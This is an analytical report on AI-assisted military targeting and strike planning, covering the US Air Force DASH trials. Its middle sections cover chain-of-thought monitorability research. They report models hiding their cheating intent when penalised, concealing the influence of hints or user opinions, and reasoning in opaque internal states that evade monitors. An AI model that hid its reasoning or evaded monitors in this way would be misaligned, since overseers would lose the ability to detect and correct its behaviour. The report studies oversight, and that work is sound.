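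The International Committee of the Red Cross and others argue that armed forces should use these tools to gain time for slower decisions. By Cukor's percentages, a target that takes 100 minutes to prepare requires 97 minutes of collecting and three of analysis. If software made the collecting ten times faster, a commander could strike after about 13 minutes. Alternatively, the staff could spend 20 minutes on analysis, reading the model's full reasoning and questioning it, and still finish in about 30 minutes.

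Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how often there is time for the extra 17 minutes. There usually is when the target is a building on a list, but often not when it is a launcher on the road, and people may die if the commander waits. Since nobody has published how many strikes in Iran were dynamic, outsiders cannot tell how often commanders faced that choice.

The evidence so far suggests that the US military has used most of the gain to strike more targets with fewer people. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, and argues that the software can speed up decisions without lowering their quality. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made strikes more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon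 cut key civilian-protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

Some critics doubt that an officer's approval means much under these conditions. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that it could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September. Written reasoning would give a conscientious officer something to question, but an officer with three minutes per target would probably not read it.

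The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary proposes a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The rule would not delay ordinary strikes. A pause that covered active launchers could leave them free to keep firing, so a workable version might apply only to planned targets from the same database. No such rule was in force after Minab, and US forces kept striking hundreds of targets a day while investigators were still working out how the school had ended up on the target list.

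## Strike planning: the US Air Force's DASH trials

Before an officer can approve a strike, staff have to choose its aircraft, weapon and support. The Pentagon has not published how long this took with Maven in Iran, but the US Air Force has published times for similar work from its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools, and military staff work through simulated battles with and without the tools.

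The experiments follow an Air Force model that splits command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the job of directing forces during an operation, and each decision feeds the next, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). The trials in 2025 took one decision each:

| Trial | Decision | Teams building tools |
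|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | What to do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it | Four companies and an Air Force team |
| DASH-2, July | Which weapons to use against a target | Six companies and an Air Force team |
| DASH-3, September | The whole plan, with routes, timing and support | Six companies and an Air Force team |

Most of the tools' users were air battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations. Canadians joined them in DASH-1 and DASH-3, and Britons joined them in DASH-3.

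In DASH-2, staff received an order on their screens to deal with a target and had to find the best available weapon. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that an answer might combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Staff also had to consider the weather and the risk to civilians. The software gave the staff a ranked list of options.

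DASH-3 covered a broader range of problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

The Air Force compared the speed, number and quality of the plans. For DASH-3 it reported the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid", but in its public account it did not define the phrase, name the judges or say how many plans they judged.

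### Whether the tools were language models

The Air Force has not disclosed what kind of AI the companies used. It told them what the software had to produce and left the design to them, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as "agentic AI", a term that often, but not always, refers to language models. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, discussed the risk of language models inventing things in DASH-3, so some teams probably used them.

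DefenseScoop watched part of DASH-2 and reported that the software often gave reasons for its rankings. It is unknown whether the software produced those reasons before or after it ranked the options, so the published times cannot show how much delay written reasoning causes. They do show how much delay would be tolerable in this work.

### Two accounts of DASH-2

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, described the results to reporters in September 2025, a few days after the U.S. Air Force published its official account. The table compares his remarks, from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), with that account, as it appears in the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

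| | The general | The official account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 8 seconds, against about 16 minutes for staff | Under 10 seconds |
| Number of plans | 10, against 3 for staff | 30 times as many as staff alone |
| Quality | Not all the plans were completely viable | Accuracy on par with people |

The two statements about quality can both be true, because people also make plans that don't work. "On par" is hard to interpret without the human error rate, which the Air Force did not give for DASH-2. In its official account, the Air Force estimates that one algorithm change, apparently to one company's tool, would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

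The errors were also subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. A reader would notice that mistake only by checking the forecast.

The speed figures are less consistent. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, while the general's figures imply that they were 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. An airman who took part said the process took about 10 minutes without AI, not 16. They may have been describing different runs or different parts of the job, so the eight-second figure is best treated as approximate.

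Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice the officer would look at the highest-ranked solutions, so a good ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

### DASH-3 and the trials of 2026

Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (January 2026), reports that in DASH-3 the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

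This compares the best tool with people in general, and Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the staff's normal training and put the staff under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages to read beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapon statistics, and people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had reworked all of that material so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

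The 97% also doesn't show that developers had solved the problem with clouds. Because of limits in the simulation, people introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in a trial called MASH, so that one company's output became the next one's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a battle manager who said that a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time, which works out to about 10 minutes each. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis of the data was still under way.

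The MASH figure is one person's impression, but it may be a better guide to the value of speed than the 400-fold gain in DASH-2, because it covers the whole task, including the work people do. If each of the three tools spent 20 seconds in turn writing out its reasoning, the added minute would lengthen a 10-minute task by 10%.

Another DASH followed in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026), gives no figures for speed or viability.

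### How much delay the work can absorb

In DASH-2, staff took 960 seconds to make three plans, or 320 seconds per plan. The software took 0.8 seconds per plan. Suppose a language model writes 20 seconds of reasoning about each of the ten plans, with all ten chains running in parallel:

(8 + 20) ÷ 10 = 2.8 seconds per plan

That is still 114 times faster than the staff. The calculation assumes that the original eight seconds stay the same, that each chain has 2,000 tokens and is generated at 100 tokens per second, and that the hardware can generate ten chains at once without slowing down. It also assumes that nobody reads the text before the staff use the plans.

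| Method | Time for the set | Time per plan | Speed per plan relative to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, three plans | 960 s | 320 s | 1 |
| Software, ten plans | 8 s | 0.8 s | 400 |
| With 20 s of reasoning, in parallel | 28 s | 2.8 s | 114 |
| With 20 s of reasoning, one plan after another | 208 s | 20.8 s | 15 |
| With 2 s of reasoning, in parallel | 10 s | 1 s | 320 |

Reading the reasoning changes the result much more than writing it does. If an officer picks one plan and spends six minutes reading the reasoning behind it, the plan is ready after 388 seconds, about two and a half times as fast as the staff produced their set. Reading all ten chains of reasoning brings the total to just over an hour, and the software is then no longer faster than the staff, even per plan.

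The companies that produced 6,000 solutions an hour would need to run about 33 chains of reasoning at once to cover every solution. They could instead let conventional software find the 300 options for each problem and have the model reason about only the top ten. That requires 200 chains an hour, or about one at a time.

### An opponent with the same software

An enemy with the same tools would also have plans after 8 seconds, while a side that requires written reasoning would have them after 28, three and a half times as long. Whether this delay matters depends on how long the remaining steps take. If both sides then need two minutes for approval and ten for the flight, their strikes land after 728 and 748 seconds, a difference of less than 3%.

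The gap matters more in a duel between missile launchers. Suppose each side spots the other's launcher at the same moment and fires as soon as it has a plan, and the missiles fly for 60 seconds. The faster side fires at 8 seconds, and its missile lands at 68 seconds. The slower side fires at 28 seconds, so it still gets its shot. It would lose the shot only if the enemy's missile took less than 20 seconds to arrive.

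But the slower side can miss a target that it would otherwise have hit. Suppose the enemy launcher fires at second 8 and drives away 70 seconds later, at second 78. The written reasoning delays the missile's landing from second 68 to second 88, after the launcher has left.

Faster software also lets a side revise its plans more often. Software that takes 8 seconds per plan can produce 450 plans in an hour, compared with 128 for software that takes 28 seconds. Most of the extra plans would be useless for aircraft already in the air, because crews cannot change course every few seconds. The extra plans would be more useful for directing jammers or small drones.

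### Why an unworkable plan costs time

All these comparisons treat the plans as equally good. But each decision in the Air Force's model feeds the next, so an early mistake affects later decisions. If the software picks an infrared weapon for a target under cloud, the next tool adds a tanker, a jammer and a route for a strike that cannot work. When someone notices the cloud, staff have to choose another weapon and may have to redo everything that followed from the first choice.

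Reasoning pays for its own delay if it prevents enough of these failures. As a rough rule:

necessary reduction in bad plans = added delay ÷ time lost per bad plan

With invented times for finding the fault, 20 seconds of reasoning would need to achieve the following:

| How the fault comes to light | Time lost | Necessary reduction in bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects the plan at once and makes another set | 8 s | Impossible to achieve |
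| An officer finds it after five minutes of checking | 300 s | 6.7 percentage points |
| The crew finds it after flying for 20 minutes | 1,200 s | 1.7 percentage points |

If 30% of plans are faulty, reasoning that cut the share to 23% would therefore make up for its delay in the second case. In the first case it could not, because even preventing every fault would save too little time. That is another reason to automate simple checks, such as comparing the weapon with the forecast. The rule is based only on time, but a bad plan can also kill people.

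The remaining faults may be hard to spot. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on an earlier stage of military planning, in which staff read a packet of documents and define the problem. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 requirements that an answer either meets or fails. The best of twenty models met 62% of the requirements. When an answer failed to include something the experts required, about 60% of the time it left the item out entirely, so an officer reading it would have had no wrong sentence to notice. The infrared weapon is the same kind of error, since the plan left out the weather.

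### A trial with reasoning on and off

No published DASH result separates the effect of written reasoning from the other differences between the tools. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it tested models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with and without asking them to reason in writing. It found that written reasoning was a highly effective safeguard against accidental violations of the laws of war. But the models were not planning air strikes for a working staff, so the test cannot show how long staff would take to reach a usable plan.

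An Air Force trial could use one language model whose reasoning can be switched off, and run it on the same problems and the same hardware under three conditions:

- The model writes no reasoning.
- The model writes its reasoning, but the staff do not see it.
- The model writes its reasoning and the staff can read it.

Comparing hidden reasoning with no reasoning would show whether writing it out improves the plans, and comparing visible reasoning with hidden reasoning would show whether reading it helps staff catch faults. The organisers could measure this directly by planting known errors, such as the wrong weapon for the weather, and recording how many the staff find and how long they take.

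The clock should run through any checking and rework until the staff have a workable plan. Stopping it at the first draft would count the time spent on reasoning but miss most of the time that reasoning could save. The organisers should also record the slowest responses and repeat the test with many requests arriving at once.

Practice may also account for some of the sevenfold gain in speed, because staff in DASH-1 always worked without the tools first and then faced a similar scenario with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). A new trial could give each problem to different crews under different conditions and randomize the order.

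Several experienced planners should judge each plan without knowing how the model made it. When four planners graded the same answers for MA-Bench, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a single judge's idea of a viable plan could shift the result considerably. Grading plans against a fixed list of requirements, with heavier penalties for dangerous errors, would also make omissions visible.

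Twenty problems, as in DASH-2, would probably be too few to show whether reasoning helps. Suppose that in 100 problems, 15 plans work only with reasoning and 5 work only without it, a net gain of 10 percentage points. If reasoning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 20 problems, the same rates would give a split of 3 to 1, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance more than 60% of the time.

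The organisers could add an opposing team using the same model with its reasoning switched off, and see how often the extra 20 seconds changes who wins. The Air Force already has some of what it would need for this test. In the July 2026 trial, its research laboratory's software measured each run in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. Ohlund wants future trials to include more game theory and problems with no perfect answer.

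## How developers' search for speed affects written reasoning

A trial with reasoning on and off would show how written reasoning affects a model's plans. OpenAI has measured how it affects oversight, and found that observers can usually predict a model's behaviour better when the model reasons for longer. But developers also want their models to answer faster and cost less, and several ways of achieving this reduce how much the model writes.

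### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
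- **Process.** The problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome.** Researchers can establish independently whether the model cheated, for example on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score combines two rates:

monitorability = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

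Detection scores from intervention tests need a correction, because the model would sometimes have given the same answer without the intervention. Suppose a model calls a parked truck a missile launcher in 40% of runs, but in 80% of runs when the prompt includes the commander's opinion that it is one. The commander's opinion accounts for half of the launcher answers in the second set, so the monitor needs to flag only half of them for a perfect detection score.

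Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but they scored very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals when it is telling users what they want to hear.

Monitors also did better when they reasoned for longer, which adds a second delay. In OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol running at high effort. Such a monitor could take longer than the model it is checking, so a monitor given only two seconds for a check before launch would probably score lower than the published results.

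### Results since the first study

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and promised to report monitorability for OpenAI's future leading models as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. They also corrected a flaw in the scoring. The original method kept every problem on which a hint appeared to change the answers, but a hint with no real effect will appear to have one about half the time by chance. The new method uses 60% of the runs to select problems and the rest to score them. With this method, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be noise.

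The evidence for a decline in monitorability is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap comes from shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also writes empty or nearly empty chains more often than Sol. The gap is especially large at medium effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol.

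Astra's scores mostly recover when it reasons for longer, but on two sets of tests they stay lower than Sol's even when both models' reasoning is the same length. One set adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the model's written reasoning looks like an independent argument. A commander's opinion could affect a targeting model in the same way, and an officer reading the reasoning would see no sign of it.

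### The monitorability tax

OpenAI tested how model size affects monitorability by training a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computing power as the smallest. It ran each model at several effort levels and compared them at equal capability. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A buyer could often get almost the same capability, with better monitorability, by running a smaller model for longer instead of a large one at low effort.

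This choice takes more computing power and can slightly reduce capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one model did not fit the trend. The study also leaves out wall-clock time, which matters most in urgent military work.

The cost in time depends on both the number of tokens and the writing speed:

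time ratio = (small model's tokens ÷ large model's tokens) × (large model's speed ÷ small model's speed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the large model writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second, taking 10 seconds, and the small model writes 3,000 tokens at 150 tokens per second, taking 20 seconds. The small model writes six times as much but takes only twice as long. The extra 10 seconds would hardly matter when planning a strike, but would use more than a quarter of the 35 seconds available in the ballistic missile example. If faster chips sped up both models tenfold, the difference would shrink to one second.

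### Asking questions after the answer

OpenAI also tried to get more information from a model after it had answered. Researchers kept the prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint. The monitor could then read the model's new reasoning and reply.

Across four models, the follow-up questions generally improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort, where the original chain of thought is shorter. Repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor had only the reply, without the new reasoning. An inquiry that asks a system why it recommended a strike should therefore also get access to the reasoning behind its reply.

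This makes acting first and explaining afterwards somewhat more useful for oversight, although a reader still can't be sure any one explanation is accurate. OpenAI scored the monitors against what the models had done, and the extra text made the monitors more accurate, so the text must contain some real information.

A system could write a short chain of reasoning, act, and then answer questions about its decision. At 100 tokens per second, a 100-token chain delays the action by one second, and a 2,000-token answer takes another 20 seconds. That is soon enough to call off a drone in flight, but a fired shell cannot be recalled, so the answer could only help a later inquiry.

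The method requires the system to store the whole exchange and keep the exact version of the model. It doesn't work for a decision model, which cannot answer questions in text. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary because it tested only a few kinds of question.

### Speed-ups that keep the text and speed-ups that cut it

Some ways to make a model faster do not change what it writes, while others shorten the reasoning or remove it:

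| Way to go faster | Effect on the written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | None |
| A small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them | None, if the large model keeps to its usual standard |
| Low-effort setting | Shorter until the buyer raises the setting |
| Training that penalises length | Shorter by default |
| Decision model | Removed |
| Reasoning in internal numbers | Shortened or removed |

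Faster hardware can greatly reduce the time a model spends writing its reasoning without shortening the reasoning itself. The 14-fold speed-up that OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol would cut 28 seconds of writing to two. A developer would have to shorten a 2,000-token chain to about 143 tokens to save as much time. In the tests of reasoning budgets, some models were less accurate when cut off at 128 tokens than when they did not reason at all.

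Even when speed doesn't matter, developers have a reason to shorten written reasoning, because every token costs money to produce. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes a customer who praises the model for using "up to 20% fewer tokens" than others. Most commercial customers benefit from this, but a military buyer who wants to read the reasoning has to find out what the shorter text leaves out.

If a supplier offers a new version that answers twice as fast, the buyer can run both versions on the same problems and compare the number of reasoning tokens. If the number is unchanged, the new version is faster because it generates tokens more quickly. If the number has halved, the buyer should test monitorability again before accepting the new version.

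### Training models to write less

Shorter reasoning does not always hide what influenced an answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models on competition mathematics with three kinds of pressure on length:

- **A fixed limit.** The software cuts off each response at a set number of tokens, and the model earns a reward only if the answer is correct by then. Responses that are already short face no further pressure.
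- **A target in the prompt.** The prompt tells the model how many tokens to use, and the model loses reward for missing the target in either direction.
- **A comparison.** The model makes several attempts at a problem and earns more for a correct answer that is shorter than the others.

They then tested the models with two kinds of misleading influence. In one test, the model had to help a user whose views were given or could be inferred. In the other, a medical question included a claim in favor of a wrong answer, for example that most of the model's colleagues believed it. A monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether the influence had changed the answer.

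Reasoning chains up to 70% shorter still revealed the influence of the user's views, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. On the medical questions, most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. But at the shortest target length, all three lost more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's usual reasoning than on how many tokens remained. One model whose reasoning had been heavily shortened scored 0.49, even though it wrote more than another model that scored 0.83. A model could therefore meet a contract's minimum token count and still have this problem, so the buyer also needs to know how much the model wrote before the supplier shortened its reasoning.

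The influence disappeared from the text in two ways. Among responses that gave the suggested wrong answer, the monitor judged that one model had ignored the suggestion in 40% of cases, up from 6%. In another model, the share that mentioned the suggestion only as support for a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. In a targeting system, the second pattern could look like a careful argument that a truck is a launcher, followed by a remark that the commander agrees.

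Shorter reasoning did more damage when an observer wanted to predict what the model would do next. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much the text helped other models predict its answer to a similar question:

gain = (accuracy with the text − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the text raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions. In most of these, it fell mainly because the models had become less consistent, so even a perfect explanation of one answer was a poorer guide to the next.

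For example, one model originally judged whether patients had diabetes almost entirely by their glucose level, and its written reasoning said so. After training, the reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but the model diagnosed diabetes in only 91% of runs for patients with diabetic levels and in about a quarter of runs for patients with normal levels. On this task the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. An officer who reads that a targeting model relies mainly on radar could be similarly misled, because the model might not rely mainly on radar the next time.

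Developers can avoid the damage in some cases. The comparison method made one model's reasoning 65% shorter while raising the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%. However, all the models were small, and none of the tests involved long sequences of actions.

Shortening a model's reasoning can also change its behaviour. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it often made models less safe, more likely to make things up or less reliable across languages. The pattern varied by method. The paper's own version, designed to protect these qualities, cut the reasoning by 19.3% and did much less harm. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers to repeat the safety tests after shortening a model's reasoning, even if the reasoning still looks clear.

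### Penalising what the text contains

A penalty on length pushes a model to write less, whatever the text contains, whereas a penalty on content pushes it to leave out particular things. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested a content penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' summary, penalising signs of cheating in the written reasoning led models to hide their intent while they went on cheating. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on its models' reasoning.

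That experiment penalized the content of the reasoning, not its length, so it is not evidence that making reasoning faster or shorter hides misconduct. But a military supplier could create the same pressure while trying to improve a product. Suppose monitoring software raises an alarm whenever the reasoning mentions exceeding orders, and the supplier trains the next version of the model to set off fewer alarms. The model might exceed its orders less often, or it might just stop writing about it. Alarms would fall either way, so the buyer would need to check the model's actions separately.

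### Text diffusion

Some new designs change how the model reasons. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. It usually needs 12 to 16 rounds of revision, whereas an ordinary model needs 256 passes to write the same amount. Each round involves more calculation than an ordinary pass, but there are far fewer to wait for.

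Between rounds, the model carries forward a draft of the text and, for each position in it, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable points, with and without counting these intermediate states as readable:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
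|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the matching ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, so in normal use it would be about a third as large.

To test whether people could read the intermediate states, Engels and colleagues restricted each blend to its eight most probable tokens. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Most tokens with non-negligible probability were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The lower figure therefore seems to describe this model better, and the model's monitorability was similar to Gemma 4's.

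This result depends on design choices that keep the blends close to real words, and Engels and colleagues warn that future models could be more opaque. DiffusionGemma can also replace a word between rounds, and the finished text won't show the change. Investigators could see those changes only if the military log also stored the drafts.

### Reasoning in internal numbers

Looped models do more of their computation between tokens. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one that can repeat a block of layers more times on harder problems instead of writing more tokens.

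Sheffield and colleagues give a formula for estimating how much hidden serial work an ordinary transformer can do:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers four times for each token would raise the depth to 20,640. A model that passed its internal state through 2,000 reasoning steps without words would reach about 10.3 million. Sheffield and colleagues count basic operations differently from Engels and colleagues, so their figures are not comparable.

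The same problem can arise between models. People can read the messages that agents exchange in ordinary text, but if the agents exchange internal numbers instead, the hidden computation can continue from one agent to the next. Buyers of multi-agent systems should therefore ask how the agents communicate as well as how each one reasons.

Greater depth makes more hidden reasoning possible, but a model may not use it to hide anything. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested two small models that could run their layers four, six or eight times per token. They gave the models a user's correct guess at the answer and used a monitor to look for signs that a model had relied on it. In some tests, they also told the models to conceal that they had used the guess.

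With those instructions, doubling the number of loops from four to eight lowered the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science. The scores based on the reasoning stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall.

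If a model writes too little, investigators may be able to learn something from its internal numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that software using those numbers could partly detect whether a model had relied on a hint, whether or not the model had written out its reasoning. The detectors still worked on new kinds of mathematics problems but not on new kinds of general questions. This is a serious weakness for military use, where the situations under investigation will often be unfamiliar.

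### Whether leading models already reason without text

No public evidence shows that any leading general-purpose model now in use does long reasoning entirely without text. Decision models write no text, but they answer in a single pass, without long reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra has raised the most concern. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers repeatedly. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeating layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but making the model larger does too.

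*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who calls monitoring of written reasoning fragile and says it is "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture. If he is right, a contract that bans looped models would not be enough to keep the written reasoning informative.

One such cause may be that better models need to write less. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can do without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning.

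Astra sometimes writes almost nothing even with reasoning on, so requiring it to reason before answering does not guarantee useful text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which suggests the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. For urgent military decisions of that kind, a buyer would need to know how often the model writes no reasoning and how well a monitor performs when it can see only the model's actions.

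## How rules that cost time have fared in past operations

Even if a model writes full and informative reasoning, the people using it may stop waiting for the text or stop reading it. No armed force has had a rule requiring models to reason in writing for long enough to show whether this happens. The nearest evidence comes from rules that slowed people down. The comparison is loose because those rules often added hours, while a model might add 20 seconds, and because software can enforce a requirement more strictly than a rule book can.

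### The Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was controlling both flights.

Commanders had made the rules for the zone slow on purpose, to prevent the friendly fire that had been common in the 1991 Gulf War. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites officials who said the airspace order was designed to slow a situation down so that headquarters could check it. A pilot who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to an officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack.

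The F-15 pilots did not make that report. They queried the helicopters electronically but got no lasting reply, told the radar controllers about the contact, and each flew past once. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and both pilots fired. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the pilots acted faster than the officers above them could respond. Yet they had no need to hurry, since slow, low-flying helicopters posed little danger to fighter jets.

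In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, attributes the shootdown partly to "practical drift", in which people's actions gradually diverge from written procedure. A unit finds an easier way to do its job, and when nothing goes wrong, the shortcut becomes normal. Other units make their own changes, and each assumes that the rest still follow the written rules. These differences do little harm until an unusual situation makes the units depend on one another.

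Leveson and colleagues describe several such gaps:

- One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them to a second controller at its edge. Crews skipped this step for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the edge and two handovers seemed a waste of effort. On the day of the shootdown, the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, and the second controller did not know they were there.
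- Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they visited a town near the border so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.
- Briefings had reduced the rules of engagement to a simpler version, so some pilots did not know everything they had to consider before firing.

Supervision did not fix the problems. Two experienced officers were on the AWACS to help its new crew, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was napping. About a week earlier, headquarters had reminded fighter pilots of their duty to report, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off from an Iraqi aircraft.

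Drift explains only part of the accident. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes, including incompatible radios and poor training in recognising helicopters. Hindsight is also a problem. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text on industrial safety, cites the researcher Sidney Dekker's objection that people may depart from procedure just as often before good outcomes as before accidents. The investigators had little reason to study the flights on which a skipped handover did no harm. The case therefore shows how a slow rule can lapse, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

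A requirement for written reasoning could lapse in the same way if several units share it. Suppose a planning cell passes a model's recommendation to a headquarters for approval. The cell stops reading the reasoning because it expects the headquarters to read it, and the headquarters stops because it assumes the cell already has. Neither knows that nobody has read the reasoning, although both can see that it was written.

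### Talon Anvil and the self-defence route

Talon Anvil was a small, secret US team, or strike cell, that directed drones and aircraft onto targets in the war against Islamic State in Syria. Strikes there were normally slow because analysts first watched drone video of a possible target, sometimes for weeks, and lawyers checked that the strike was legal. Troops in danger could bypass much of this by invoking self-defence and calling in aircraft directly.

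By late 2018, the task force behind the cell was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it requested, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). Its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines, but the rules also covered threats to allied forces, and "hostile intent" was enough to justify a strike even if nobody had fired. A second Times report said the cell began claiming self-defence for nearly every strike because this let it act quickly with little oversight.

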